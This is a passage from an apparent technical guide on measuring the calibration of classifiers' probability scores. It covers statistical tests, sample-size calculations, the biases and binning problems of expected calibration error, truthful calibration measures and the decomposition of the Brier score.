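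These bands usually hold at each point separately, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes for the CORP version. With ten bins, a calibrated system has about a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside a 90% band, so a single point outside is weak evidence of miscalibration. The simulation also treats the cases as independent. Twenty near-identical emails from one mailing carry little more information than one email, so the band is too narrow when the sample is full of such copies.

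A confidence band looks similar, but it surrounds the observed frequencies and gives the range of true frequencies that fit the data. At the score of 0.9, the 95% interval is 0.815 to 0.885 with 400 cases and 0.74 to 0.96 with 40. For most users, this band is the more useful of the two because it shows how wrong the scores could be. For example, the business makes money on a yes only when it has at least a 0.88 chance of being right. The 400 cases show that 0.9 overstates this chance, but 0.88 is just inside the interval, so they don't quite settle whether acting on these answers loses money.

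### Tests that reduce the diagram to one verdict

A formal test computes a single number from the cases. The p-value is the probability that a calibrated system would produce a number at least as extreme. By convention, a tester rejects calibration if the p-value is below 0.05. Different tests compute different numbers, so they can detect different errors.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test (1980) squares the difference between the expected and observed number of yes cases in each bin, divides it by the variance that number would have if the system were calibrated, and sums the results. At the score of 0.9, the expected number is 360, the observed number is 340 and the variance is 400 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36, which gives 400 / 36 = 11.1. The score of 0.1 also gives 11.1 and the score of 0.5 gives 0, for a total of 22.2. On fresh data with three bins, a calibrated system's total exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the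 time, so the test clearly rejects calibration.

Medical researchers often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, but statisticians advise against it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, object that the grouping is artificial, the p-value shows neither the kind nor the size of the error, and the test often misses real errors. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* attributes the missed errors to the number of bins, since each extra bin raises the total that a calibrated system can reach by chance. The test also squares each error, which removes the information about whether the predicted probability was too high or too low.

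Spiegelhalter's Z, from 1986, needs no bins. It compares the Brier score with the value expected if the confidence scores were calibrated, which is the average of p(1 − p). For the 1,000 answers, the expected value is 0.122 and the actual Brier score is 0.154. The difference is 4.7 standard errors, so Z = 4.7, and the test rejects calibration when Z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. A positive Z means that the squared errors are larger than the confidence scores imply.

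Z is the sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p) over the cases, where y is the outcome and p is the score, divided by the standard error of that sum. The factor 1 − 2p is 0 at a score of 0.5, so errors there don't affect Z, however large they are. The factor also has opposite signs above and below 0.5, so errors in the same direction on either side can cancel. For example, if equal numbers of cases score 0.9 and 0.1, and yes is right for 85% of the first group and 5% of the second, both scores are 0.05 too high but Z is 0.

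This weakness of the test seems to have mattered in practice. *The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* developed a model to help ambulance crews decide whether to take a patient to hospital. The initial model had a Z of −3.668, so the researchers adjusted the weight of the positive class to two decimal places until Z was no longer significant, at 0.111. The adjusted model passed the test, but its probabilities were still too low on average, with 1.042 times as many events observed as expected (95% interval 1.02 to 1.07). Once a model has been tuned to pass a test, its result on the same data is no longer independent evidence of calibration.

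The calibration slope and intercept describe the error and also allow a test. The method goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958. The tester converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from it:

log-odds of yes = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

A calibrated system has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, too high at the top and too low at the bottom. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid and should be further from the middle. A negative intercept means that the scores are too high in general, and a positive one that they are too low. (Many researchers fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, so that it measures only the general shift.)

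In the running example, a score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20 and the observed 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73, so the slope is 1.73 / 2.20 = 0.79 and the intercept is 0. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so the stated risks were too high and too extreme.

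The table applies these measures to three sets of cases. The last row is the first row's pattern with a tenth of the data.

| Observed frequency at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | Cases | Hosmer-Lemeshow (rejects above 7.8) | Spiegelhalter's Z (rejects beyond ±1.96) | Slope | Intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 | 1,000 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.50, 0.05 | 1,000 | 22.2 | 0 | 1.02 | −0.33 |
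| 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 | 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0 |

The second row shows why the slope is not enough on its own. It is almost exactly 1, although the scores are wrong at both ends, and only the intercept reveals the error. The name "calibration slope" is misleading, and Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers explicitly described the slope as a measure of calibration. Even together, the slope and intercept can miss an error, because they describe only a smooth, one-directional distortion. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if the scores are too high in one range and too low in the next, the fitted line runs between them and can look perfect.

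Once the labels exist, computing several of these measures takes little extra work. *Calzone*, a free library for medical AI from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), computes all of them and produces reliability diagrams. The FDA warns that wrong labels or unrepresentative cases make all the results misleading.

### Simulated labels and the best possible test

The simulation behind consistency bands also gives a test of calibration based on any measure of error, even one whose sampling distribution has no known formula. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compute the measure on the real data, then on many simulated datasets. For each simulated dataset, they redraw the predictions with replacement, because a different sample would have had different scores, and then draw labels from the stated probabilities. The p-value is the share of simulated results at least as large as the real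 one. The test works for the whole vector of probabilities as well as for the top label.

Take the ECE, which is 0.04 for the running example. With 1,000 cases, a calibrated system would show an ECE of about 0.015, so 0.04 is large. With 100 cases it would show about 0.047, so a gap of 0.04 is smaller than calibration itself would typically produce. (This upward bias is one reason to distrust raw ECE figures from small samples.)

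A system with a smaller measured gap can therefore fail the test while one with a larger gap passes. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports an example on 8,000 labelled images. Its test rejected one corrected version of an image classifier with an ECE of 1.69% but passed another with an ECE of 1.76%.

Lee and colleagues designed T-Cal to be the best possible test. It divides the same data into 2, 4, 8 and more bins. For each number of bins, it computes the average squared gap and subtracts the part expected from sampling noise alone, so that the result averages zero for a calibrated system. It then compares each result with simulated ones and rejects calibration if any is significant, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Few bins work well for detecting broad errors, and many bins work well for errors that change direction over a short range. When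 Lee and colleagues simulated an error that alternated between too high and too low, T-Cal did better as the sample grew, but the slope-and-intercept test and a test with a fixed number of bins did not.

They prove that T-Cal is minimax optimal, meaning roughly that no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a much better worst case. More important for a tester is their limit on what any test can do. The smallest average error that a test can reliably detect shrinks with the number of labels n in proportion to

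n^(−2s / (4s + K − 1))

where K is the number of options and s measures how smoothly the error changes with the score. If s = 1, which means that the error can't change faster than some fixed rate, the exponent is −2/5 for a yes/no question. Halving the detectable error then takes 5.7 times as many labels. For a question with ten options, when the tester checks the whole vector, the exponent is −2/13 and halving takes about 90 times as many. This is a much stronger reason to test the top label than mere convenience.

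Lee and colleagues show that a calibration test needs some assumption about smoothness. If the error may be any continuous function of the score, no test with a 5% rate of false alarms can guarantee more than a 5% chance of catching an average error of 0.1, whatever the sample size, because the errors could alternate so quickly that they cancel out within every bin. This matters less for systems that round their scores. Jev's probabilities are multiples of 0.01, so a yes/no question has at most 101 different scores, and with enough labels a tester could check each one separately. Few testers will have enough labels, so in practice they also assume that nearby scores, such as 0.90 and 0.91, have similar errors.

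### How many labels a test needs

Most of these difficulties come down to the number of labelled cases, and a tester can calculate it in advance. Three things go into the calculation: the error worth catching, the accepted rate of false alarms, and the power, which is the chance that the test catches the error if it exists. For a stated probability p, a true frequency q, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of cases needed at that score is about

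n = (1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.85, this is (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.0025, or about 316.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Labelled cases needed at that score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 316 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1,856 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 783 |

Small calibration errors take many examples to detect because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between confidence and observed frequency. A gap of the same size also takes more examples to detect near 0.5, where outcomes vary most.

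These cases all have the same score. If 40% of a niche's inputs score 0.9, a random sample needs about 790 labelled cases to include 316 with that score. But scoring inputs costs almost nothing, so the tester can run the system first and label only those that score 0.9.

Labelling roughly 300 cases is reasonable for one niche, but fifty niches would need more than 15,000 labels to check a single score for a single size of error. Fifty tests at the 5% level will also raise two or three false alarms on average, even if every niche is perfectly calibrated. Lowering the level to 0.1% for each test keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the requirement to about 660 cases per niche, or 33,000 in all. There are more efficient ways to use labels, but the number required is why almost nobody tests a zero-shot system niche by niche.

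Medical statisticians suggest numbers of the same order. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who didn't for a precise calibration curve, and consider it defensible to estimate only the slope and intercept in smaller samples. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) simulated validation studies and found that 100 or even 200 patients in each group did not always give precise estimates, especially of calibration. In its worked example, a precise calibration slope required 531 events. Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating the sample size for each model and setting instead of using rules of thumb.

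Measuring calibration also takes more data than measuring discrimination. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (2025) reports a planned study that needed 347 patients to measure discrimination with the desired precision and 949 to measure the calibration slope. A dataset large enough to establish a system's AUROC may therefore be too small to measure its calibration precisely.

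### When a test finds nothing

With 40 labelled cases at a score of 0.9 and a true frequency of 0.85, an exact test at the 5% level rejects calibration only about 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, it finds no significant miscalibration, which readers tend to take to mean that the system is calibrated.

Published studies sometimes treat a failure to detect miscalibration as evidence of good calibration. *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain* (2026) tested a model that predicts lasting pain after lung surgery. On new patients, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave a p-value of 0.765 and the calibration slope was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 1.02. Because the interval included 1, the study reported "excellent calibration". But the interval also includes 0.51, and with that slope and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 0.9 would correspond to a true risk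 of about 0.75. The data are consistent with both good and poor calibration, and the best single estimate, 0.76, indicates moderate overconfidence.

Lee and colleagues state that a failure to reject is not evidence that a system is calibrated, but add that one may use the classifier as if it were until evidence to the contrary appears. This is sensible advice after a test on 8,000 images but bad advice after a test on 40 cases, which would probably have given the same result for a system miscalibrated by five points.

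Large samples cause the opposite problem. No real system is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data every test rejects every system. On 40,000 images, Lee and colleagues' test rejected a corrected image classifier whose ECE was 0.46%, an error few users would care about. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) tested three models of low birth weight on a million births held out from training. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values of essentially zero, although one was very well calibrated. When that model predicted a 5% risk, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%.

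Those two figures come from a confidence band for the whole curve. Unlike the usual bands, it holds at every score simultaneously with 95% confidence, and assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. The method computes strict limits for the frequency in every range of scores in the data. Since the curve can't go down, an upper limit for one range also applies to every lower score, and a lower limit applies to every higher score. The band keeps the tightest limits at each point.

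The band also allows an inverted test of calibration. An ordinary test presumes that the system is calibrated and looks for evidence against it, so a lack of data favours the system. The inverted test presumes that the scores are off by more than some tolerance, say 0.05, and accepts the system only if the whole band lies within 0.05 of the diagonal. A lack of data then counts against the system, which is appropriate when someone is about to rely on its scores. With 40 cases at a score of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.85, the interval of 0.74 to 0.96 fails this test. Even a perfectly calibrated system would need roughly 300 to 400 cases at that score for a good chance of passing. For the full curve, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues put the minimum for a usefully narrow band at about 5,000 cases.

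## Expected calibration error and its replacements

Most papers reduce a reliability diagram to a single number, the ECE, by averaging the gaps in its bins in proportion to the number of cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − mean score|

For the 1,000 yes/no answers, this gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the stated probabilities are off by four percentage points on average.

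Because ECE is an average, it can hide a large error that affects few cases. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 980 answers, all scored at or below 0.9. It gives another 20 answers a score of 0.95 and gets nine of them right. The gap in the bin above 0.9 is 0.5, but the ECE is only 0.01. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.5, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for risk-averse applications. However, the smallest bin often determines the result. A bin that holds one case with a score of 0.6 has a gap of 0.4 if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, however good the classifier is.

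Class-wise calibration error measures whether the probability of every option can be trusted, including the options the classifier didn't choose. The tester computes an ECE for each option separately and averages them. In the support-ticket example, 90 of the 100 tickets sent to billing at 0.8 belonged to billing, and 70 of the 100 sent to technical at 0.8 belonged to technical. The classifier was right on 80% of the tickets overall, so the top-label ECE is 0. Suppose it split the remaining 0.2 equally between the other two teams, and the misrouted tickets also belonged equally to those two teams. The share of tickets that belonged to billing was then 0.9 where its probability was 0.8, and 0.15 where its probability was 0.1. These gaps of 0.1 and 0.05 average 0.075. Technical has the same error and sales has none, so the class-wise error is 0.05.

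Class-wise error shrinks as the list of options grows, because it averages over all options and most get almost no probability on most inputs. On the banking queries, which have 77 options, it cannot exceed 2/77, or 0.026, so an error of 0.02 is terrible there but quite good on a yes/no question.

People use "ECE" for two quantities. The true ECE is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency at each exact score, taken over the whole population. The binned ECE estimates it from a sample. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines both and explains that they differ because sampling error distorts each bin's averages and because opposite errors inside one bin can cancel.

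### Few labels push ECE up

A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true ECE of 0, but its binned ECE is almost never 0. Sampling error raises the observed frequency in some bins and lowers it in others, and these errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap.

A calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 will have an ECE of about 0.07 on average when tested on 300 labels in 15 bins of 20, because of sampling error. Near a score of 0.5, the standard error of a bin's observed frequency is √(0.25 / 20) = 0.11, and the average absolute gap between that frequency and the bin's mean score is about 0.8 times that, or 0.09. The gaps are smaller in bins near 0 and 1. For scores spread this way, the average ECE is about 0.31 × √(bins / labels).

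| Labels | 5 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Every entry in the table should be 0. A system with a true ECE of 0.05, tested on 10,000 labels, would show about 0.05 and look better than a perfectly calibrated system tested on 300. The upward bias is smaller when scores cluster near 0 and 1, where outcomes vary less. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives the equivalent result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. For this version, a calibrated classifier with K bins, n labels and evenly spread scores shows about K / (6n).

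The bias matters most for well-calibrated systems, because the noise mostly cancels when the true gaps are much larger than the sampling error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias on 176 real yes/no classifiers, replacing the real labels with simulated ones drawn from known frequencies so that the true ECE was known. The median true ECE was 0.012, and most methods that estimate the frequencies and measure the gaps on the same cases overestimated the true ECE in 69% to 98% of trials.

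### The number of bins can decide the result

Splitting a bin either raises the ECE or leaves it unchanged. With a single bin, the 1,000 answers have an ECE of 0, because the mean score and the share of yes cases are both 0.5. When the 400 answers near 0.9 had four distinct scores, their average gap was 0.05 with one bin or two, but 0.06 with four. If every case has its own score and its own bin, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores has an ECE of about 0.33 however many labels the tester collects.

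Too few bins hide calibration errors and too many produce false ones. The right number depends on how the error varies with the confidence score, which the tester doesn't know. Chatterjee and Barber took four ready-made sentiment classifiers, estimated their calibration error on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, and compared each estimate with one from a pool of 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but not for the other two. One bin for every 20 reviews gave estimates that were too high at every sample size.

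The number of bins can also change which of two systems looks better. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared many saved versions of one small image classifier on a task with 100 classes. Under the usual top-label error, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000.

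The kind of bin also affects the estimate. In Berta and colleagues' comparison, 15 equal-count bins estimated the ECE of yes/no classifiers about as accurately as their own much more elaborate method, but 15 equal-width bins did significantly worse. Rounded scores can also fall on the boundary between equal-width bins. With ten bins, a score of exactly 0.90 belongs to the ninth bin under one convention and the tenth under another. Jev returns many scores on these boundaries because it rounds to two decimals.

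### A tiny change in the scores can change ECE from 0 to 0.5

Suppose half of the cases are yes and a classifier always returns 0.5. Its ECE is 0. If the scores change to 0.501 for the yes cases and 0.499 for the no cases, the ECE rises to 0.499, because the observed frequency of yes is now 1 among cases scored 0.501 and 0 among cases scored 0.499. Gopalan and Hu (2025) use this example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* to argue that ECE is a poor guide to how badly calibrated a system is, since a change in the scores too small for anyone to notice would make the system calibrated again.

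Binned ECE can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a classifier scores half the examples 0.499, all of them negative, and the other half 0.501, all of them positive. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0, but with an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is almost 0.5.

The example is artificial, but real scores also vary. Jev's probabilities shifted by 0.012 on average between identical requests, enough to move many cases across a boundary.

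### Better estimates of the same quantity

Debiased estimators, such as T-Cal, subtract the gap that sampling error alone would produce. The correction is simplest with squared gaps. If a bin holds n cases and a share f of them are yes, the tester subtracts f(1 − f) / (n − 1) from the squared gap. At a score of 0.9, with 340 yes answers among 400, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0003, so most of the gap remains. With 34 among 40, the correction is 0.0033, which is more than the squared gap, so noise alone could explain it. The correction doesn't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

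Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE avoids bins. The tester sorts the cases by score, computes outcome minus score for each, multiplies each result by that of the next case, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same score but independent outcomes, so the products average about zero if the scores are calibrated. If both neighbours come from the group at 0.9, where yes is right 85% of the time, each difference averages −0.05 and the product averages 0.0025, the square of the gap. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the measure's expected value never exceeds the true squared ECE, and that the measure comes close to it when the calibration error doesn't swing up and down too often as the score rises.

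Some such condition is unavoidable. They show that if the scores can take every value in some range around 0.5, then any method of estimating the squared ECE from scores and labels has a population on which its average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, however many labels it uses. Lee and colleagues found the same obstacle for calibration tests, and rounding the scores avoids it in both cases.

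Kernel estimators replace the bins with a weighted average around each score, in which nearby cases count more. This removes the bin boundaries, but the tester still has to choose how wide an area to average over, by hand or with an automatic rule. The upward bias also remains. On questions with three or more options, the kernel method in Berta and colleagues' comparison overestimated calibration error in 99% of trials.

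V-ECE uses some labelled cases to learn the direction of the error and others to measure its size. It fits a recalibration function on four-fifths of the cases to estimate whether the true frequency at each score is above or below the score. On the remaining fifth, it averages outcome minus score where the function lies above the score, and score minus outcome where it lies below. It repeats this until each fifth has served once as the test set. If the true frequency at a score of 0.9 is 0.85, the right direction is "below", and 0.9 minus the outcome averages 0.05, which is the true error. A wrong direction makes the average contribution negative, so mistakes in the fitted function lower the estimate and can't inflate it.

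V-ECE and its variants tend to underestimate the true value. They overestimated it in only 13% to 34% of the yes/no trials, and the median estimate was 84% of the true value for yes/no questions and 72% for questions with more options. A V-ECE figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated classifier

The true ECE can jump when the scores change slightly, so better estimates of it can too. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. If moving scores of 0.499 and 0.501 to 0.5 makes them perfectly calibrated, the distance is at most 0.001, because each score changes by 0.001.

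For the 1,000 answers, changing every 0.9 to 0.85 and every 0.1 to 0.15 makes the scores calibrated, with an average change of 0.04. A smaller change may be enough. Suppose one sender accounts for 22 of the wrong answers at 0.9 and 22 of the wrong answers at 0.1. Moving only those 44 cases to 0.5 leaves 340 yes answers among 378 at 0.9 and 38 among 378 at 0.1, so both groups are almost exactly calibrated. The average change is then 44 × 0.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.018. The distance therefore depends on the information in the inputs as well as on the scores and outcomes.

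Calibration distance is hard to measure. Gopalan and Hu show that exactly the same scores and outcomes can occur with a distance of 0.05 or 0.005. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large problems. It also proves that the number of labels needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. A classifier that accepts any text has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs.

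A related quantity is easy to estimate. The smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed in 2008, is the largest value of

average of w(score) × (outcome − score)

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the score itself. If the score moves by 0.01, the weight can move by at most 0.01. Without this limit on the rate of change, the largest value is the true ECE. For the 1,000 answers, an unlimited weight can be −1 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.1, which gives 0.04. A limited weight can differ by at most 0.8 between those two scores, which gives 0.016.

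*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the smooth error is always within a factor of two of the lower distance to calibration. The lower distance is the smallest average change to the scores that could make them calibrated, across all sets of inputs consistent with the observed scores and outcomes. In the example, the lower distance must be between 0.008 and 0.032. The true distance can be larger, but it is at most four times the square root of the lower distance.

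Smooth calibration measures have a drawback for anyone who acts on a threshold. The table shows three classifiers on a population where half the cases are yes, with a user who answers yes whenever the score is above 0.5.

| Score for yes cases | Score for no cases | ECE | Smooth calibration error | User's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.0005 | 100% |
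| 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.0005 | 0% |

The smooth error is nearly 0 in the last row, although the user is always wrong. Gopalan and Hu show that ECE does limit such losses. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a user who trusts the scores loses at most twice the true ECE per decision, compared with someone who knows the frequency behind each score. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the smooth error does not limit losses by itself, but does if the user adds a little random noise to the scores before acting. With noise, the user in the last row is right about half the time, as a score near 0.5 implies.

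### Improving the measured error by misreporting

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. ECE is not truthful. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases with true probabilities spread between 1/3 and 2/3. On 1,000 cases in ten equal-count bins, a forecaster who reports the exact probabilities gets an ECE of about 0.04, all of it noise. One who always says 0.5 has all the cases in one large group and gets about 0.013. Even always saying 0.51, which is miscalibrated, gives about 0.015.

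A developer who tries ten configurations and keeps the one with the lowest ECE will tend to pick one with coarse, uninformative scores, even without intending to. A scale of five verbal phrases, like the one Cook and Song tested, also gets a somewhat lower ECE because it fills at most five bins. Hartline and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration have the same flaw. On any sample, replacing every score with the average score never raises the measured error.

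One alternative to expected calibration error is the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, the tester splits the cases into those with scores below it and those at or above it. The tester sums score minus outcome in each part, squares each sum, adds the two squares, and divides by the square of the number of cases. The measure is the average of this result over all cut-offs. For the 1,000 answers, any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 gives sums of −20 and 20, so the measure is 0.8 × (400 + 400) / 1,000,000 = 0.00064.

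Truthfulness follows because the variances of independent outcomes add. The expected square of a part's total is the square of the forecaster's own error plus the variance of the outcomes in that part. The variances have the same sum however the cases are divided into parts, so a forecaster can't reduce the noise by grouping cases together, and the other term is 0 for honest reports. Ordinary binned ECE divides by the size of each bin, so noise adds less per case in large bins. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error is 0.00024 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for the one who always says 0.5, and these should be close because both forecasters are calibrated.

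Squared gaps in equal-count bins are also truthful, and using them requires a small change to existing software. Lu and colleagues extended the idea to several options. The class-wise version needs no correction, but the top-label version does, because a forecaster can change which option is on top and therefore which question is scored. The correction adds the error rate divided by the number of cases. On their image classifiers, these truthful versions showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

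All of this assumes that the forecaster makes every prediction before seeing any outcome. A weather forecaster sees each day's weather before predicting the next, and can use it to lower the ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in three equal blocks: fair coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. Suppose each block has 100 rounds and 56 flips come up yes. An honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has an ECE of 0.02 because of the uneven flips. A dishonest forecaster, having seen the flips, also says 0.5 for 12 of the events that certainly won't happen. Now 56 of the 112 predictions of 0.5 come up yes, so the ECE is exactly 0.

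Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can rule this out completely. Any measure that shrinks to 0 for calibrated forecasts as cases accumulate, and stays above 0 for miscalibrated ones, will sometimes reward a false report, even if the outcomes are independent. The reason is bad luck. If ten fair flips all come up no, an honest forecaster looks miscalibrated at 0.5, and saying 0.5 for ten certain events afterwards would hide it. (Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related results in 2026 under slightly different definitions.)

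Such runs are rare, though, and the possible gain can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which an honest forecaster's expected error is at most slightly above the best that any strategy can achieve, and the excess shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds. They do this by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure and adding a small amount of squared error. Testing a zero-shot system on a fixed set of questions doesn't require any of this, because the system answers without seeing the outcomes.

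### What to ask about a reported ECE

An ECE means little without the number of labels and bins. A perfectly calibrated system with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of roughly 0.31 × √(bins / labels), so a reported 0.06 from 300 labels in 15 bins is compatible with perfect calibration. The ECE of simulated labels, as in a calibration test, is a better comparison than this formula. It also helps to know whether the bins had equal widths or equal counts, and whether the ranking of systems stays the same with 20 bins instead of 10.

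The reader also needs to know which probability the tester used. In the earlier yes/no example where the errors at 0.9 and 0.1 cancelled, the ECE was 0 for the probability of the chosen answer and 0.04 for the probability of yes. An ECE computed from Jev's "confidence" value measures something different from both.

A tester with many tasks can pool all the cases or compute an ECE for each task and average them. If the billing and technical tickets were separate tasks, the pooled ECE would be 0 and the average 0.1. But noise raises the average more than the pooled ECE, because each task has fewer labels. With 40 tasks of 300 labels each and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated system with evenly spread scores would have an average ECE of about 0.07 and a pooled ECE of about 0.01. A large difference may therefore come from errors that cancel in the pool or from noise in the separate tasks. The tester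 can only tell which by comparing each task's ECE with its ECE on simulated labels.

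## Proper scoring rules and what they add

A program that always outputs the base rate gets an excellent result even on a truthful version of ECE. A proper scoring rule also measures how informative the scores are. It assigns each probability forecast a penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. It needs no bins, because the tester computes the penalty for each case and then averages.

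The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes/no questions, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given to yes and y is 1 if yes was right and 0 if not. When p is 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. The average over the 1,000 answers in the running example is 0.154. Brier's original version, which also handles more than two options, adds up the squared differences for every option, so on a yes/no question it gives twice the usual figure.

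The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A confidence score of 0.9 gives a log loss of 0.105 if the answer is yes and 2.303 if it is no. The average over the 1,000 answers is 0.487. Lower is better for both rules.

### Why honest probabilities get the lowest expected penalty

Suppose the true chance of yes is q and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier penalty is

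q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only if p = q, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

The absolute difference |p − y| is not a proper scoring rule. If y = 1 with probability q, its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p. When q is 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. A developer who chose among models by this measure would tend to end up with scores of 0 and 1.

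The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, repeats an example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% gets a better (lower) expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, 0.1 against 0.1125, even though it rules the event out. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens.

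This is a practical problem with Jev, which rounds to two decimals and often returns a probability of exactly zero. If even one such option turns out to be right, the average log loss is infinite. A tester has to replace the zeros with a small number before computing the loss, and the result depends on the number chosen. Each such case has a log loss of 5.3 if the replacement is 0.005 and 6.9 if it is 0.001.

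### Splitting the Brier score into parts

Take all the cases that received the same score p, and let f be the share of them that were yes. The algebra is the same as before with f in place of q, so the average penalty in this group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over all groups, weighted by their size, gives

Brier score = average of (p − f)² + average of f(1 − f)

The first part is the squared calibration error. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) call the second part refinement. It measures how mixed the groups are and is low if each group is almost all yes or almost all no.

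The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the second part further in 1973. Let b be the base rate of yes. The variance of all the outcomes, b(1 − b), equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around b. Substituting this gives

Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a confusing name, since a high value means bad calibration. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the population.

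In the running example, two groups of 400 cases each have a calibration error of 0.05, so reliability is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002. Their frequencies of 0.85 and 0.15 are each 0.35 from the base rate of 0.5, so resolution is 0.8 × 0.1225 = 0.098. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250. The Brier score is therefore 0.002 − 0.098 + 0.250 = 0.154. Perfect recalibration would lower it only to 0.152, even though a business that needed a chance of at least 0.88 lost money because of the error at 0.9.

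Two systems can also have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. The table compares four systems on a population where half of the answers are yes.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.250 | 0.154 |
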